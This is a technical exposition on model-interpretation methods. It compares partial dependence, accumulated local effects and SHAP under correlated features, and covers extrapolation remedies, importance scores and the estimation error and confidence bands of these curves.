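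The hospital example relies on obesity affecting heart rate, which conditional SHAP can't establish from association alone. If a third factor caused both obesity and the change in heart rate, conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit, but losing weight wouldn't change the prediction. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but note that analysts often don't know them.

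They propose splitting each conditional SHAP value into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. When a feature's value is revealed, the first step puts this value into the model without updating the features that are still unknown. The second step updates those features to fit the new value. Each part is the change in the expected prediction at the corresponding step, averaged over all orders of revealing the features.

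In Janzing and colleagues' example of two features that are always equal, conditional SHAP gave each feature ¼. The share of x₁ is entirely direct, and the share of x₂ comes entirely through x₁. In court, this split would show that race has no direct effect on the prediction. But the direct part for x₁ is only ¼, while its interventional SHAP value is ½, so the direct parts can't simply replace interventional SHAP in a comparison with a PD curve.

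### Remedies and their costs

An analyst can first check whether the features are dependent. Molnar and colleagues warn that two features can have near-zero correlation and still depend strongly on each other, for instance if one is high whenever the other is either very low or very high. They recommend also using at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.

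Many PD plots have small marks along the horizontal axis to show where the feature's observed values lie. In Apley and Zhu's experiments, such marks would have covered the whole axis, because each feature on its own took values throughout its range. Gaps in the data appear only when an analyst looks at both features together.

A scatter plot reveals such gaps for two features, but many features require a numerical measure. Hooker (2004), in *Diagnosing extrapolation*, defined the extrapolation risk of a point x as

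R(x) = u(x) / (u(x) + p(x)),

where p(x) is the density of the training data at x and u(x) is the density if observations were spread evenly over the feature space. R is close to 1 where data are scarce and ½ where they are as dense as an even spread. An analyst could report the average R of the points behind each part of a PD curve. This requires an estimate of p, which is hard to obtain with many features.

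Another option is to limit the range over which the curve is used. Hooker and Mentch draw an ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the observation's other features. They knew the distribution in their simulation, so they could mark two standard deviations either side of the expected value, but with real data the analyst has to estimate these limits. The solid part is a safer reference for one observation's attribution, but it doesn't cover larger changes in the feature.

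Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts to get a corrected PD curve could be strongly misleading, because each part of the curve would average over different observations. Changes due to x₂ would then appear as effects of x₁, as in an M plot. ALE avoids this, though it has other faults. Another option is to divide the feature space into regions where PD estimates are more certain, so that each curve describes only its own region. Herbinger does this in a doctoral thesis, for curves that show how a learning algorithm's settings affect its performance.

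In *Generalized functional ANOVA diagnostics for high-dimensional functions of dependent variables* (2007), Hooker kept the full range but gave less weight to unlikely combinations. The method looks for a function f₁ of the chosen feature and a function f₋₁ of all the others that minimise

∫ ( f(x) − f₁(x₁) − f₋₁(x₋₁) )² · p(x) dx.

Errors in empty regions get almost no weight because p(x) is close to zero there. The method again needs an estimate of p, and it has to find f₁ and f₋₁ at the same time, though f₋₁ may be a complicated function of many features. Apley and Zhu considered it much more cumbersome than ALE.

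Grouping correlated features lets an analyst check their joint effect, which the data can determine. In the table of four models, the PD slope for x₁ ranges from 0 to 11, but if x₁ and x₂ rise together by 1, every model's prediction rises by 1. The two SHAP values also add up to 3 in every model. An analyst can therefore compare the group's total attribution with a curve computed by moving both features together. This comparison can't show how the model divides the effect between the two features.

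*Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) applies this idea to a random forest that recognised rock glaciers in the Andes, using 1,000 locations and 46 features. Forty of the features described image texture, and many of these were strongly correlated. Brenning replaced groups of features with principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The plotting software moved along a component, converted each point back to the original features and computed the forest's prediction, so the forest did not need retraining.

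Three plots along principal components of the full feature set replaced 46 separate plots and covered 71.6% of the variance in the features. When Brenning grouped only the texture features, the first component was roughly their overall average, and higher values went with a higher predicted probability of a rock glacier. Other components are harder to describe, such as the second, which contrasts some texture features with the rest and takes expert knowledge to interpret. Principal components are uncorrelated but can still be dependent unless the data are normally distributed, so PD curves along them may extrapolate to some extent.

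Conditional sampling replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features. To do this, Borgonovo and colleagues convert every feature to a normal scale and predict the chosen feature from the others. They then shuffle the prediction errors among the observations and convert the results back. They prove that the new rows follow the distribution of the original data if the features are jointly normal on the converted scale, which means that a Gaussian copula describes their dependence.

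In the Boston regression, this method reduced the permutation importance of the share of land zoned for large plots from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, which generates artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. Both methods aim to produce realistic rows, but their results differ by a factor of 75. Molnar and colleagues note that conditional sampling is especially difficult with many continuous features. They also warn against using conditional results as a substitute for unconditional ones, because the two measure different things. For example, two features that carry nearly the same information can each have a low conditional importance even if the model relies heavily on both.

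## Does ALE solve the problem, and what does it get wrong?

ALE avoids most of the extrapolation that distorts PD curves, and it recovers the effect of any feature that does not interact with others. But when a feature interacts with a correlated feature, its ALE curve includes part of the interaction. Specialists disagree about whether this is a fault.

### What short moves achieve

In the four-row example, a faulty prediction of 43 at (3, 0) doubled the PD value at x₁ = 3. The ALE curve for the same rows doesn't change, because ALE moves each row only to the ends of its own interval and none reaches (3, 0).

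In Apley and Zhu's simulation, the observations lie close to the line x₂ = x₁. With 200 observations and 40 quantile intervals, each interval would be about 0.025 wide, half the standard deviation of the noise around the line. ALE moves an observation by at most this width, so it stays among its neighbours, whereas PD moves some observations across almost the whole range.

M curves stay near the data too, but ALE's differences also cancel every term of the model that doesn't contain the chosen feature.

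Apley and Zhu use data on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington to show how much the choice between PD and ALE can matter. They trained a neural network to predict hourly rentals from eleven features, including the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which also reflects humidity and wind. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rises until about 26 °C and then falls. The PD curve for the same network keeps rising, even above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu attribute the difference to extrapolation and consider the ALE curve closer to common sense. This example is weaker evidence than their simulations, because nobody knows the correct curve for the network, and interactions between correlated features can also make PD and ALE differ.

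ALE doesn't help if the data don't determine the model even locally. In the earlier table, x₁ and x₂ were equal in every observation, and the four models had PD slopes for x₁ of 1, 0, 2 and 11. Their ALE slopes are the same. Even a tiny change in x₁ with x₂ held fixed moves a point off the line where all the data lie, and the four models already disagree there.

### The guarantee for additive models

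If the model is additive, the difference for any row in interval k is fⱼ(zₖ) − fⱼ(zₖ₋₁), whatever the row's other feature values. Summing over the intervals cancels the intermediate terms and leaves fⱼ(v) − fⱼ(z₀). ALE therefore recovers each term of an additive model up to a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. The same is true of a single feature that enters the model additively, even if the other features interact with each other.

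PD has the same guarantee, but it requires the fitted model to be additive. PD failed in Apley and Zhu's simulations because the fitted tree was not additive in the corners without data, even though the outcome was the additive function x₁ + x₂². ALE needs the model to be additive only near the data.

Apley and Zhu extend the result to interactions. If a model has interactions among at most k features, the ALE effects for groups of k features recover them, apart from terms that involve fewer features. PD has this property too.

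When a model multiplies a function of one feature by a function of the others, PD recovers the shape of the first function, up to a constant factor, even if the features are dependent. ALE is guaranteed to do so only if they are independent. Apley and Zhu doubt that recovering this shape is desirable when the features are dependent.

### Where PD and ALE part

The simplest case is the model f = x₁·x₂, where both features are standard normal and have correlation ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is

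PD₁(v) = E[ v·X₂ ] = v·E[X₂] = 0.

For ALE, the slope of the prediction with respect to x₁ is x₂. Among observations with x₁ = z, the average of x₂ is ρz, so

ALE₁(v) = ∫ ρz dz − constant = ρv²/2 − ρ/2 = ρ(v² − 1)/2.

The constant is ρ/2 because the average of X₁² is 1 and the curve has to average zero. The PD curve is flat for every ρ, while the ALE curve is U-shaped if ρ is positive, an upside-down U if ρ is negative, and flat only if ρ is zero.

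Apley and Zhu think it is unclear whether main effects are meaningful when dependent features interact strongly, and which of the two curves is more meaningful. They do offer an argument for ALE. If ρ is large and positive, x₁ and x₂ usually have the same sign, so raising x₁ usually raises the prediction when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative, as a quadratic effect would. However, they call the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret the main effects without the interaction.

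The choice does matter when the curve serves as a reference for local explanations. The slope of the ALE curve at v is the average ICE slope of observations near v, while the slope of the PD curve averages the ICE slopes of all observations, including those far from v. With ρ = 0.9, observations with x₁ = 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8, so their average ICE slope, and therefore the ALE slope, is 1.8. The PD slope there is 0. For a typical observation with x₁ = 2, a LIME explanation with a narrow neighbourhood and no bins would give x₁ a coefficient near 1.8, which matches the ALE slope but not the PD slope.

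Both methods account for the whole model. The ALE interaction surface for the two features is x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁² + x₂²)/2. Adding the two ALE curves and the mean prediction, ρ, to this surface gives x₁x₂. PD assigns the whole product to the interaction, while ALE assigns some of it to the main effects.

### Average SHAP values and the ALE curve

The model f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ adds separate effects to the product. With the same standard normal features, the PD curve for x₁ is v. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 + 2x₂, which averages 1 + 2ρz among observations with x₁ = z, so

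ALE₁(v) = v + ρ(v² − 1).

The interventional SHAP value is φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ, as in the earlier worked example. Among observations with x₁ = v, x₂ averages ρv, so the SHAP value averages v + ρv² − ρ, which equals the ALE curve.

A smooth trend drawn through the SHAP dependence plot for this model would therefore be the ALE curve. At ρ = 0.3, the trend falls for x₁ below about −1.67, while the PD curve rises everywhere. The falling section is not an error, because observations with such low x₁ have an average x₂ below −0.5, where raising x₁ lowers the prediction.

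This match between ALE and the average SHAP value is a coincidence, however. ALE halves the product's contribution because the integral of z is z²/2, and SHAP halves it because two features share the interaction. A different interaction breaks the match. For f = x₁·x₂², the PD curve is v, because X₂² averages 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂², and its average among observations with x₁ = z is the conditional variance plus the squared conditional mean, 1 − ρ² + ρ²z². Integrating gives

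ALE₁(v) = (1 − ρ²)v + ρ²v³/3.

The SHAP value is the average of the PD reading, x₁, and the ICE reading, x₁x₂². Its average among observations with x₁ = v is

(1 − ρ²/2)v + ρ²v³/2.

The table shows the three quantities at x₁ = 2.

| Correlation ρ | PD | ALE | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.54 | 4.43 |

For an interaction of the form x₁·h(x₂), where x₁ and h(x₂) both average zero, let r(v) be the average of h(x₂) among observations with x₁ = v. Up to constants, the interaction contributes ∫ r(z) dz to the ALE curve and ½·v·r(v) to the average SHAP value. These contributions agree everywhere if r(v) is proportional to v. With normal features, this is true for h(x₂) = x₂ but not for h(x₂) = x₂² − 1. A correct SHAP dependence plot may therefore have a trend that follows neither the PD curve nor the ALE curve.

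### Grömping's objection

Grömping regards ALE's handling of interactions as a serious flaw. Her example is the model

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂,

where x₁ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The PD curve for x₂ is 210 + 0.5·x₂ at every correlation, but the ALE curve depends on the correlation.

| Correlation | ALE curve for x₂, without the constant | Slope at 40 | Slope at 50 | Slope at 60 |
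|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2.3·x₂ − 0.018·x₂² | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5·x₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −1.3·x₂ + 0.018·x₂² | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The quadratic term in the ALE curve comes entirely from the interaction and is exactly half the quadratic term in the M curve. Grömping argues that ALE has the same problem with local changes that M plots have with predictions. In her view, Apley and Zhu's defence of ALE would apply equally well to M plots. She concludes that PD is the only conceptually convincing choice for a model that predicts correctly everywhere.

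The comparison with M plots goes too far in one respect. If the model ignores a feature, all the differences that ALE accumulates are zero and its curve is flat, whereas an M curve can still rise. Other features influence an ALE curve only through their interactions with the plotted feature. The distortion in Grömping's example is also moderate. Between 40 and 60, which covers about 95% of observations, both curves rise by 10, and the only difference is that ALE distributes the rise unevenly.

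Her objection still matters in practice. Suppose two branches of a bank use the same model, and their applicants have the same range of incomes and debts, but income and debt are correlated differently at each branch. The ALE curves for debt could bend in opposite directions, while the PD curves would be identical. An analyst who saw only the ALE curves might think the branches used different models.

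Grömping also tested the curves on random forests, each trained on 2,000 observations from her model. At a correlation of −0.9, a forest that considered one randomly chosen feature at each split and a forest that considered both each had an R² of 95.3% on the training data. On an even grid over the whole feature space, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified linear model.

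For the forest with the larger error, the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat, although the correct PD curve rises by 0.5 per unit. The ALE curve rose at about the right rate in the middle of the range and fell slightly near the ends. Grömping says she is not confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable, but in this test ALE came closer to the truth than PD did.

### The stratified PD plot

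Grömping's alternative is a stratified PD plot. The analyst groups the observations by a correlated feature, for instance into quarters by x₁, and averages the ICE curves within each group. Each group's curve covers only the values of the plotted feature that occur in that group.

This limits how far the observations move, and each curve averages over the same observations along its whole length. Grömping advises against the simpler approach of trimming each ICE curve separately and then averaging, because this moves the average towards an M curve. REPID also draws one curve per group, but it groups observations by the shapes of their ICE curves, whereas Grömping groups them by a correlated feature that the analyst chooses.

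For the forest with the larger error, the stratified curves rose in the three groups with higher x₁ and fell slightly in the group with the lowest x₁. The formula's slope in that lowest group averages about 0.25, so the fall reflects the forest's errors, which the plot can't correct although it can reduce extrapolation.

Grömping also applied the method to the fuel economy of 392 cars, where engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. She divided the cars into five groups by horsepower. The fuel economy predicted by a random forest fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. A single PD or ALE curve would have averaged these patterns. Grouping by one feature may leave strong correlations with others, but Grömping suggests that here horsepower stood in for related features, such as weight and the number of cylinders.

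The same data provide some support for ALE. A linear model with several interactions fitted about as well as the forest, with an R² of 87.6% against 87.9%. For horsepower, the forest's PD and ALE curves and the linear model's ALE curve were similar, but the linear model's PD curve differed. According to Grömping, this is probably because the linear model predicts large interaction effects for rare combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine. These predictions enter the PD average but not the ALE curve.

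### Interval width and sparse data

ALE also depends on the intervals, which the analyst has to choose. In the four-row example, the total rise of the ALE curve for x₁ changes with the number of intervals.

| Number of intervals | Rows in each | Rise from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 3 | Uses the prediction at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | No |

With one interval, every row moves from 0 to 3, as in the PD calculation, so the rise is the same as that of the PD curve. ALE then has the same extrapolation problem as PD. With four intervals, the moves are short, but each step of the curve depends on a single row. (One of the four intervals contains only the row at x₁ = 0 and has almost no width.)

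Apley and Zhu prove that the estimate converges to the true ALE curve as the intervals shrink, provided the sample grows fast enough to keep many observations in each interval. The proof doesn't give the right number of intervals for a particular dataset. They used 100 for the bicycle data, with about 174 hourly observations in each.

Quantile intervals always contain data, but they can be very wide where the data are sparse. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and uses 40 intervals, so that the top interval holds the 25 highest incomes. If these range from 200,000 to 2 million, ALE computes the model's prediction for each of the 25 people at both incomes. For most of them, at least one of these incomes is far from their own, and the model may have to extrapolate. Equal-width intervals would keep the changes in income small but leave many intervals with no applicants. An analyst should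 check the width of the intervals at the ends of the curve before relying on it there.

A two-feature ALE plot has a similar problem with empty cells, which the software has to fill with values from nearby cells. Apley and Zhu prove that the values filled in outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex area that contains all the observations, don't affect the surface inside it. The proof doesn't cover empty cells inside the hull.

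### Features without a natural order

Apley and Zhu order categories, such as the purposes of a loan, to limit extrapolation. For each pair of categories, they measure how much the distribution of each other feature differs between the two, and add up these differences. They then use multidimensional scaling to place the categories on a map where similar ones lie close together, and order them by their first coordinate.

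If people who borrow for cars resemble people who borrow for furniture, these two purposes will tend to be neighbours. Changing one into the other then produces realistic applications, while changing a furniture loan into a business loan might not.

In an additive model, the order of the categories does not affect their relative heights, because the steps between them add up to the same totals, but it can when the model has interactions. If furniture lies between cars and business, their difference is the sum of two steps, each averaged over different applicants. Another order could change the result, so the gap between two distant categories is a poor reference for a SHAP value. PD compares all categories over the same applicants, although some of the combinations may be unrealistic.

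### An ALE curve is not one individual's path

An ALE curve joins many local effects, each measured on different observations. Apley and Zhu warn against reading it as the path that one observation's prediction would follow if the feature changed over its whole range, even when the model is additive. If two features are strongly correlated, changing one over its whole range while holding the other fixed takes the observation far outside the data. The warning also applies to PD curves.

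When features interact, the ALE curve may not resemble any individual's path. For f = x₁·x₂ with ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve is 0.45·(v² − 1), which is U-shaped, while every ICE curve is a straight line with slope x₂. For an observation at (−2, −1.8), raising x₁ to 2 changes the prediction from 3.6 to −3.6, although the ALE curve has the same height at both values of x₁ and might suggest no change.

The slope of an ALE curve near an observation's feature value is a better guide to that observation than the curve's height. The slope comes from observations with similar values of the feature. The height accumulates changes in prediction across the whole range below that value, measured on observations that may have little in common with the one being explained. In a lending model, the ALE curve for income may combine the effect of a small raise for low earners with the effect of a small raise for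 high earners. It doesn't show what the model would predict if a low earner became a high earner and nothing else changed.

### Measuring importance with ALE

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, turn ALE curves into importance scores. Their simplest score is the variance of the centred curve over the data,

ALE main importance = Var[ ALEⱼ(Xⱼ) ].

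In an additive model, this is the variance of the feature's own term, fⱼ(Xⱼ). It also equals the average squared interventional SHAP value, so an analyst can check one ranking of features against the other.

Correlation with other features doesn't lower a feature's ALE importance score. For the model f = x₁ and two standard normal features with correlation ρ, ALE gives x₁ an importance of 1 and x₂ an importance of 0. The average squared conditional SHAP values are 1 − 3ρ²/4 for x₁ and ρ²/4 for x₂. Both approach ¼ as ρ approaches 1, although the model never uses x₂.

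Zhu and Apley reject the common requirement that importance scores add up to the variance of the predictions. For f = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of −0.9, the predictions have a variance of only 0.2 because the two terms nearly cancel. Each feature would get a score of 0.1, although each term has a variance of 1. These low scores would be especially misleading if the features later varied more independently.

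The main score can miss a feature whose effects have opposite signs, because its ALE curve may be flat. Zhu and Apley therefore add a total score that includes interactions. They keep the individual changes within each interval instead of averaging them, and join one change from each interval to form a curve. The total score is the variance over the whole collection of these curves. They prove that the total score is never below the main score, and that the two are equal only if the feature enters the model additively.

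One version joins changes of the same rank, so the smallest change in one interval is joined to the smallest in the next. Applying its definition to f = x₁·x₂ gives the following scores for x₁.

| Correlation ρ | Main score | Total score | Average squared SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total score can exceed the SHAP score because it counts the whole interaction towards each feature, while SHAP splits it. The gap between the total and main scores is 1 − ρ², so it shrinks as the correlation rises, even though the model's formula doesn't change. It shrinks because ALE treats more of the interaction as a main effect, which Grömping criticised. So a small gap is weak evidence that strongly correlated features don't interact in the model.

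Joining changes by rank also inflates the total score for models with jagged predictions, such as random forests and boosted trees. If the changes within an interval differ only because of noise, joining by rank puts all the smallest changes on one path and all the largest on another, so the paths drift apart. A second version joins changes from observations with similar values of the other features, so much of the noise averages out along each path.

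Zhu and Apley compared their total ALE scores with permutation importance and SHAP-based importance on simulated and real data. The rankings agreed closely when the model extrapolated well. When it extrapolated poorly, the ALE scores were closer to the features' known importance, and with smaller training samples they varied less between repetitions.

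## How much error is in the curves themselves?

An analyst computes a PD or ALE curve from a limited number of rows, using a model trained on a limited number of rows. Different rows would have produced a somewhat different curve, so a mismatch between an attribution and a curve means little if it is smaller than the curve's error.

The size of the error in a curve depends on what the curve is meant to describe. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish the PD curve of the fitted model from the PD curve of the true function f\*(x) = E[ Y | X = x ], the average outcome among people with features x. Checking an explanation requires only the fitted model's curve. If the curve is meant to describe the true function's PD, any error in the model also counts as an error in the curve.

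In their example, a researcher trains a random forest on 60% of a dataset of 918 people to predict heart disease. The curve for age (an M curve) has a small bump around 55. The bump might disappear if the researcher drew the curve from other patients. Or it might be a stable feature of this forest that a forest trained on other patients would lack. In that case, the bump is not reliable evidence about heart disease, but a correct explanation of this forest's predictions should still reflect it.

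### Four parts of the error

Heiß and colleagues split the error of a curve into four parts. Let T(v) be the true function's curve, C(v) the fitted model's curve over the whole population, and Ĉ(v) the estimate of C(v) from n rows. Averages and variances with the subscript f are taken over models trained on different samples, and those with the subscript D are taken over the samples used to estimate the curve.

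- Model bias, E_f[C] − T: the learning method errs in the same direction on average.
- Estimation bias, E_f E_D[Ĉ − C]: computing the curve from a sample shifts it in one direction on average.
- Model variance, Var_f( E_D[Ĉ] ): different training samples produce different models.
- Estimation variance, E_f( Var_D[Ĉ] ): different rows produce different curves for the same model.

The mean squared error relative to the true curve is

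(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

When an analyst checks an explanation, the target is the fitted model, so only the two estimation parts of the error count. An ICE curve has neither part because it does not average over rows.

The model bias of a PD curve is the bias of the model's predictions, averaged over the other features' values, so it includes extrapolation error. The model variance can't exceed the average variance of the individual predictions, and it is often smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel.

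A PD curve provably has no estimation bias if the analyst computes it on holdout data. The proof doesn't cover training data, because the model was fitted to those rows. ALE can have estimation bias even on holdout data, because its intervals have a finite width and some may be empty.

### Why ALE needs more data

For one model, the estimation variance of a PD curve is

Var_D[ Ĉ(v) ] = (1/n) · Var[ f(v, X₋ⱼ) ].

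This is the usual formula for the variance of an average, applied to the heights of the ICE curves at v. Using four times as many rows halves the standard error.

In the four-row example, the ICE curves at v = 3 have heights of 3, 10, 10 and 17. Their sample variance is 32.7, so the PD value of 10 has a standard error of √(32.7/4), or about 2.9. Much of this error comes from differences in the curves' overall level. If we centre each ICE curve on its own mean, the heights become 1.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 7.5, and the standard error falls to 1.2.

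The remaining variation comes from the interaction. If the model were x₁ + x₂, all four centred curves would have a height of 1.5 at v = 3. Heiß and colleagues prove that this holds generally: a centred PD curve has no estimation variance if its feature takes part in no interaction in the model. (An analyst who centres on the feature values of each new sample, and not on a fixed grid, still gets small shifts of the whole curve.)

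ALE averages over the rows in one interval at a time. Given how many rows fall in each interval, its estimation variance is

Σₖ σₖ² / nₖ,

where σₖ² is the variance of the changes in prediction in interval k, and the sum runs over the intervals up to v. With K equally filled intervals, nₖ is n/K, so each term has the factor K/n where PD has 1/n. A lender with 1,000 applicants and 40 intervals averages 1,000 predictions for each point of a PD curve, but only 25 changes for each step of an ALE curve. Chance variation in which rows fall into which interval adds some further variance.

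Whether narrower intervals increase the variance depends on the model. In a smooth model, halving the interval width roughly halves the changes in prediction and so divides σₖ² by about four. There are then twice as many terms, each with half as many rows, so the total variance stays about the same. A decision tree's prediction jumps at a split, and the jump doesn't shrink with the interval. If the size of the jump varies between rows, doubling K doubles the jump's contribution to the variance.

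### What the simulation found

Heiß and colleagues tested this on three known functions, with 1,250 or 10,000 observations. They trained two kinds of model: XGBoost, and a generalized additive model (GAM) made of smooth curves with added pairwise interactions. Each came in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. They repeated each combination 30 times with new data and compared three ways of computing the curves:

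- on the training data, using all observations for both the model and the curve
- on holdout data, with 80% of observations for the model and 20% for the curve
- by five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, draws each one's curve on the fifth of the data it did not see, and averages the five curves.

One of the functions was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The correct centred PD curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1. The table shows the errors for x₁, averaged over the curve, with tuned XGBoost and holdout data. Each estimated curve is compared with the true curve of the same type.

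| Curve | Observations | Mean squared error | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.54 | 0.012 |
| PD | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| ALE | 1,250 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.026 |
| ALE | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The PD error is nearly all bias, probably from extrapolation, and increasing the sample eightfold reduced that bias by only about a fifth. ALE had higher variance than PD in the smaller sample but much less bias, so its total error was lower. The tuned GAM, whose form suits this function, had a PD error of only 0.009 with 1,250 observations.

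A second function, introduced by Friedman, has independent features. It contains the interaction 10·sin(πx₁x₂), among other terms. For XGBoost with 1,250 observations, Heiß and colleagues separated the two kinds of variance by keeping each trained model fixed and drawing its curve from 30 new datasets. These are the results for x₁:

| Model and curve | Source of variance | Training data | Holdout data | Cross-validation |
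|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, PD | Model | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| | Estimation | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Tuned, ALE | Model | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| | Estimation | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| Overfitted, PD | Model | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| | Estimation | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Overfitted, ALE | Model | 0.429 | 1.520 | 0.085 |
| | Estimation | 0.596 | 3.140 | 0.573 |

The holdout set is a fifth the size of the training data, so the estimation variance of the overfitted model's PD curve is five times as large on holdout data as on training data, as the 1/n formula predicts. Most of the variance in PD comes from the model, while most of the variance in ALE on holdout data comes from estimation. With the overfitted model, the two parts together give a standard deviation of about 2.2, although the true curve for x₁ rises by only about 7.

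The overfitted model's PD curve for x₄ varied as much as its curve for x₁, even though x₄ takes part in no interaction in the true function. Without interactions, a centred PD curve should have no estimation variance, but Heiß and colleagues point out that XGBoost can learn interactions that the true function doesn't contain. When they applied PD to the true function, the error for x₄ was negligible even in small samples.

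### Training data or holdout data?

Some practitioners prefer to compute the curves on holdout data because the model may have overfitted its training data, while others prefer training data because there is more of it. Earlier work found that this choice can bias SHAP values and some importance measures, but nobody had systematically tested its effect on PD and ALE.

In the simulation, computing PD curves on training data caused no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. With 1,250 observations, the tuned XGBoost model's PD error for x₁ in the correlated setting was 0.281 on training data, 0.301 on holdout data and 0.295 with cross-validation. For ALE, training data often gave less bias in the smaller samples. This may be because small holdout sets leave some ALE intervals empty. By a rough calculation, if 250 holdout observations fall into about 100 equally likely intervals, around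 eight intervals will be empty, whereas with all 1,250 observations an empty interval is very unlikely.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative, especially for models that may be overfitted. They tested only two classes of model and a few features, and did not consider data that differ from the training population.

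Cross-validation is less suitable for checking an explanation. It lowers model variance by averaging the curves of five models, none of which is the model whose prediction the analyst wants to explain. If that model is overfitted, its curve may be jagged, and averaging could smooth away the part that produced the attribution. The analyst should instead compute the curve from the deployed model, using as many relevant rows as possible.

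Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, also argues against computing ALE on a training or test subset. After validation, developers usually retrain the final model on all the data, and Okoli would compute the curve for that model on the same full dataset.

### Bands with the model fixed

A confidence band shows the uncertainty around a curve. The simplest kind keeps the model fixed and covers only estimation variance. For a PD curve, Molnar and colleagues use

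Ĉ(v) ± t · s(v)/√n,

where s(v) is the standard deviation of the ICE heights at v and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the four-row example, the 95% band at v = 3 is 10 ± 9.1 for the uncentred curve. The band is pointwise, meaning that it has a 95% chance of covering the fitted model's curve at any one value. The chance that it covers the whole curve is lower.

For ALE, an analyst can bootstrap the data by repeatedly drawing n rows at random with replacement and recomputing the curve with the same model. The spread of the resulting curves gives the band. The quantiles differ between resamples, so intervals based on them would too, and the analyst couldn't average the curves point by point. Okoli solves this by setting the intervals once from the full dataset. Okoli also criticises software that bases ALE bands on the t-distribution, because nothing guarantees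 that ALE values follow it. This objection matters most for intervals with few rows, since averages of many independent values are roughly normal.

### Bands from refitted models

To include model variance, the analyst has to retrain the model. Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, do this for PD:

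1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data.
2. Train a new model on it.
3. Compute that model's PD curve from the same sample, on a fixed grid.
4. Repeat many times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles at each grid value.

They checked the method on 3,000 simulated observations with a linear regression, where a standard formula gives the standard error. The bootstrap standard error of the PD slope was 0.012, compared with 0.013 from the formula. A revised version, *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* (Cook, Modig and Palmer, 2024), focuses on this slope.

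In the 2021 paper, Cook and colleagues applied the method to about 3,000 house sales in Ames, Iowa. A neural network's predicted price fell with the age of the house, but for houses older than about 80 years the band for the slope included zero. ALE bands were wider than PD bands and the ALE curves were "more jagged", which they attribute to the smaller number of observations behind each step. This was a main reason they chose PD.

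They also drew bands for SHAP values. For each retrained model, they set the feature to a grid value in every row, computed the feature's SHAP value in each row and averaged the results. For a support vector machine, the bands were wide for house age and other features, which suggests that the attributions depended heavily on which sales were in the training data.

Refitted models share much of their data, so they differ less than models trained on independent samples would. Molnar and colleagues average the PD curves of m refitted models, each computed on the rows left out of its training sample, and estimate the variance of the average as

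(1/m + c) · s²,

where s² is the variance of the m curves at a given value. Without a correction, c is zero. The correction sets c to the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. If 63.2% of the rows go into training and m is 15, c is 0.58, and the corrected band is about three times as wide as the uncorrected one.

They tested both versions in 10,000 repetitions with linear models, trees and random forests. Uncorrected 95% bands covered the learning method's average curve only 33% to 59% of the time, and corrected bands covered it 80% to 98% of the time. They recommend about 15 refits. With more refits, the uncorrected 1/m term keeps shrinking although the data contain no new information, and coverage gets worse.

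Missing data add another source of error. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, found that the bands from refitting the model are usually too narrow when the analyst fills each gap with a single value. Filling the gaps several times and combining the results usually brought coverage close to 95%. A lender whose applicants often leave out their income would therefore understate the uncertainty if it filled in the missing incomes once and only refit the model.

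### Which band suits which question

Okoli keeps the model fixed and resamples only the data when the dataset is large and the model has been properly validated, but considers refitting mandatory when the dataset is too small to split into training and test sets. In an example that modelled the average maths scores of 160 schools, the refit bands were generally much wider than the fixed-model bands. With the wider bands, most of the apparent effects overlapped the range that Okoli would expect from purely random features.

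This rule suits an analyst who wants to generalise beyond the sample. The fixed-model band is the right one for checking an explanation of a particular model, even if the dataset is small, because other models that training might have produced are irrelevant. A refit band would be too wide, so an attribution that misdescribes the model could fall inside it.

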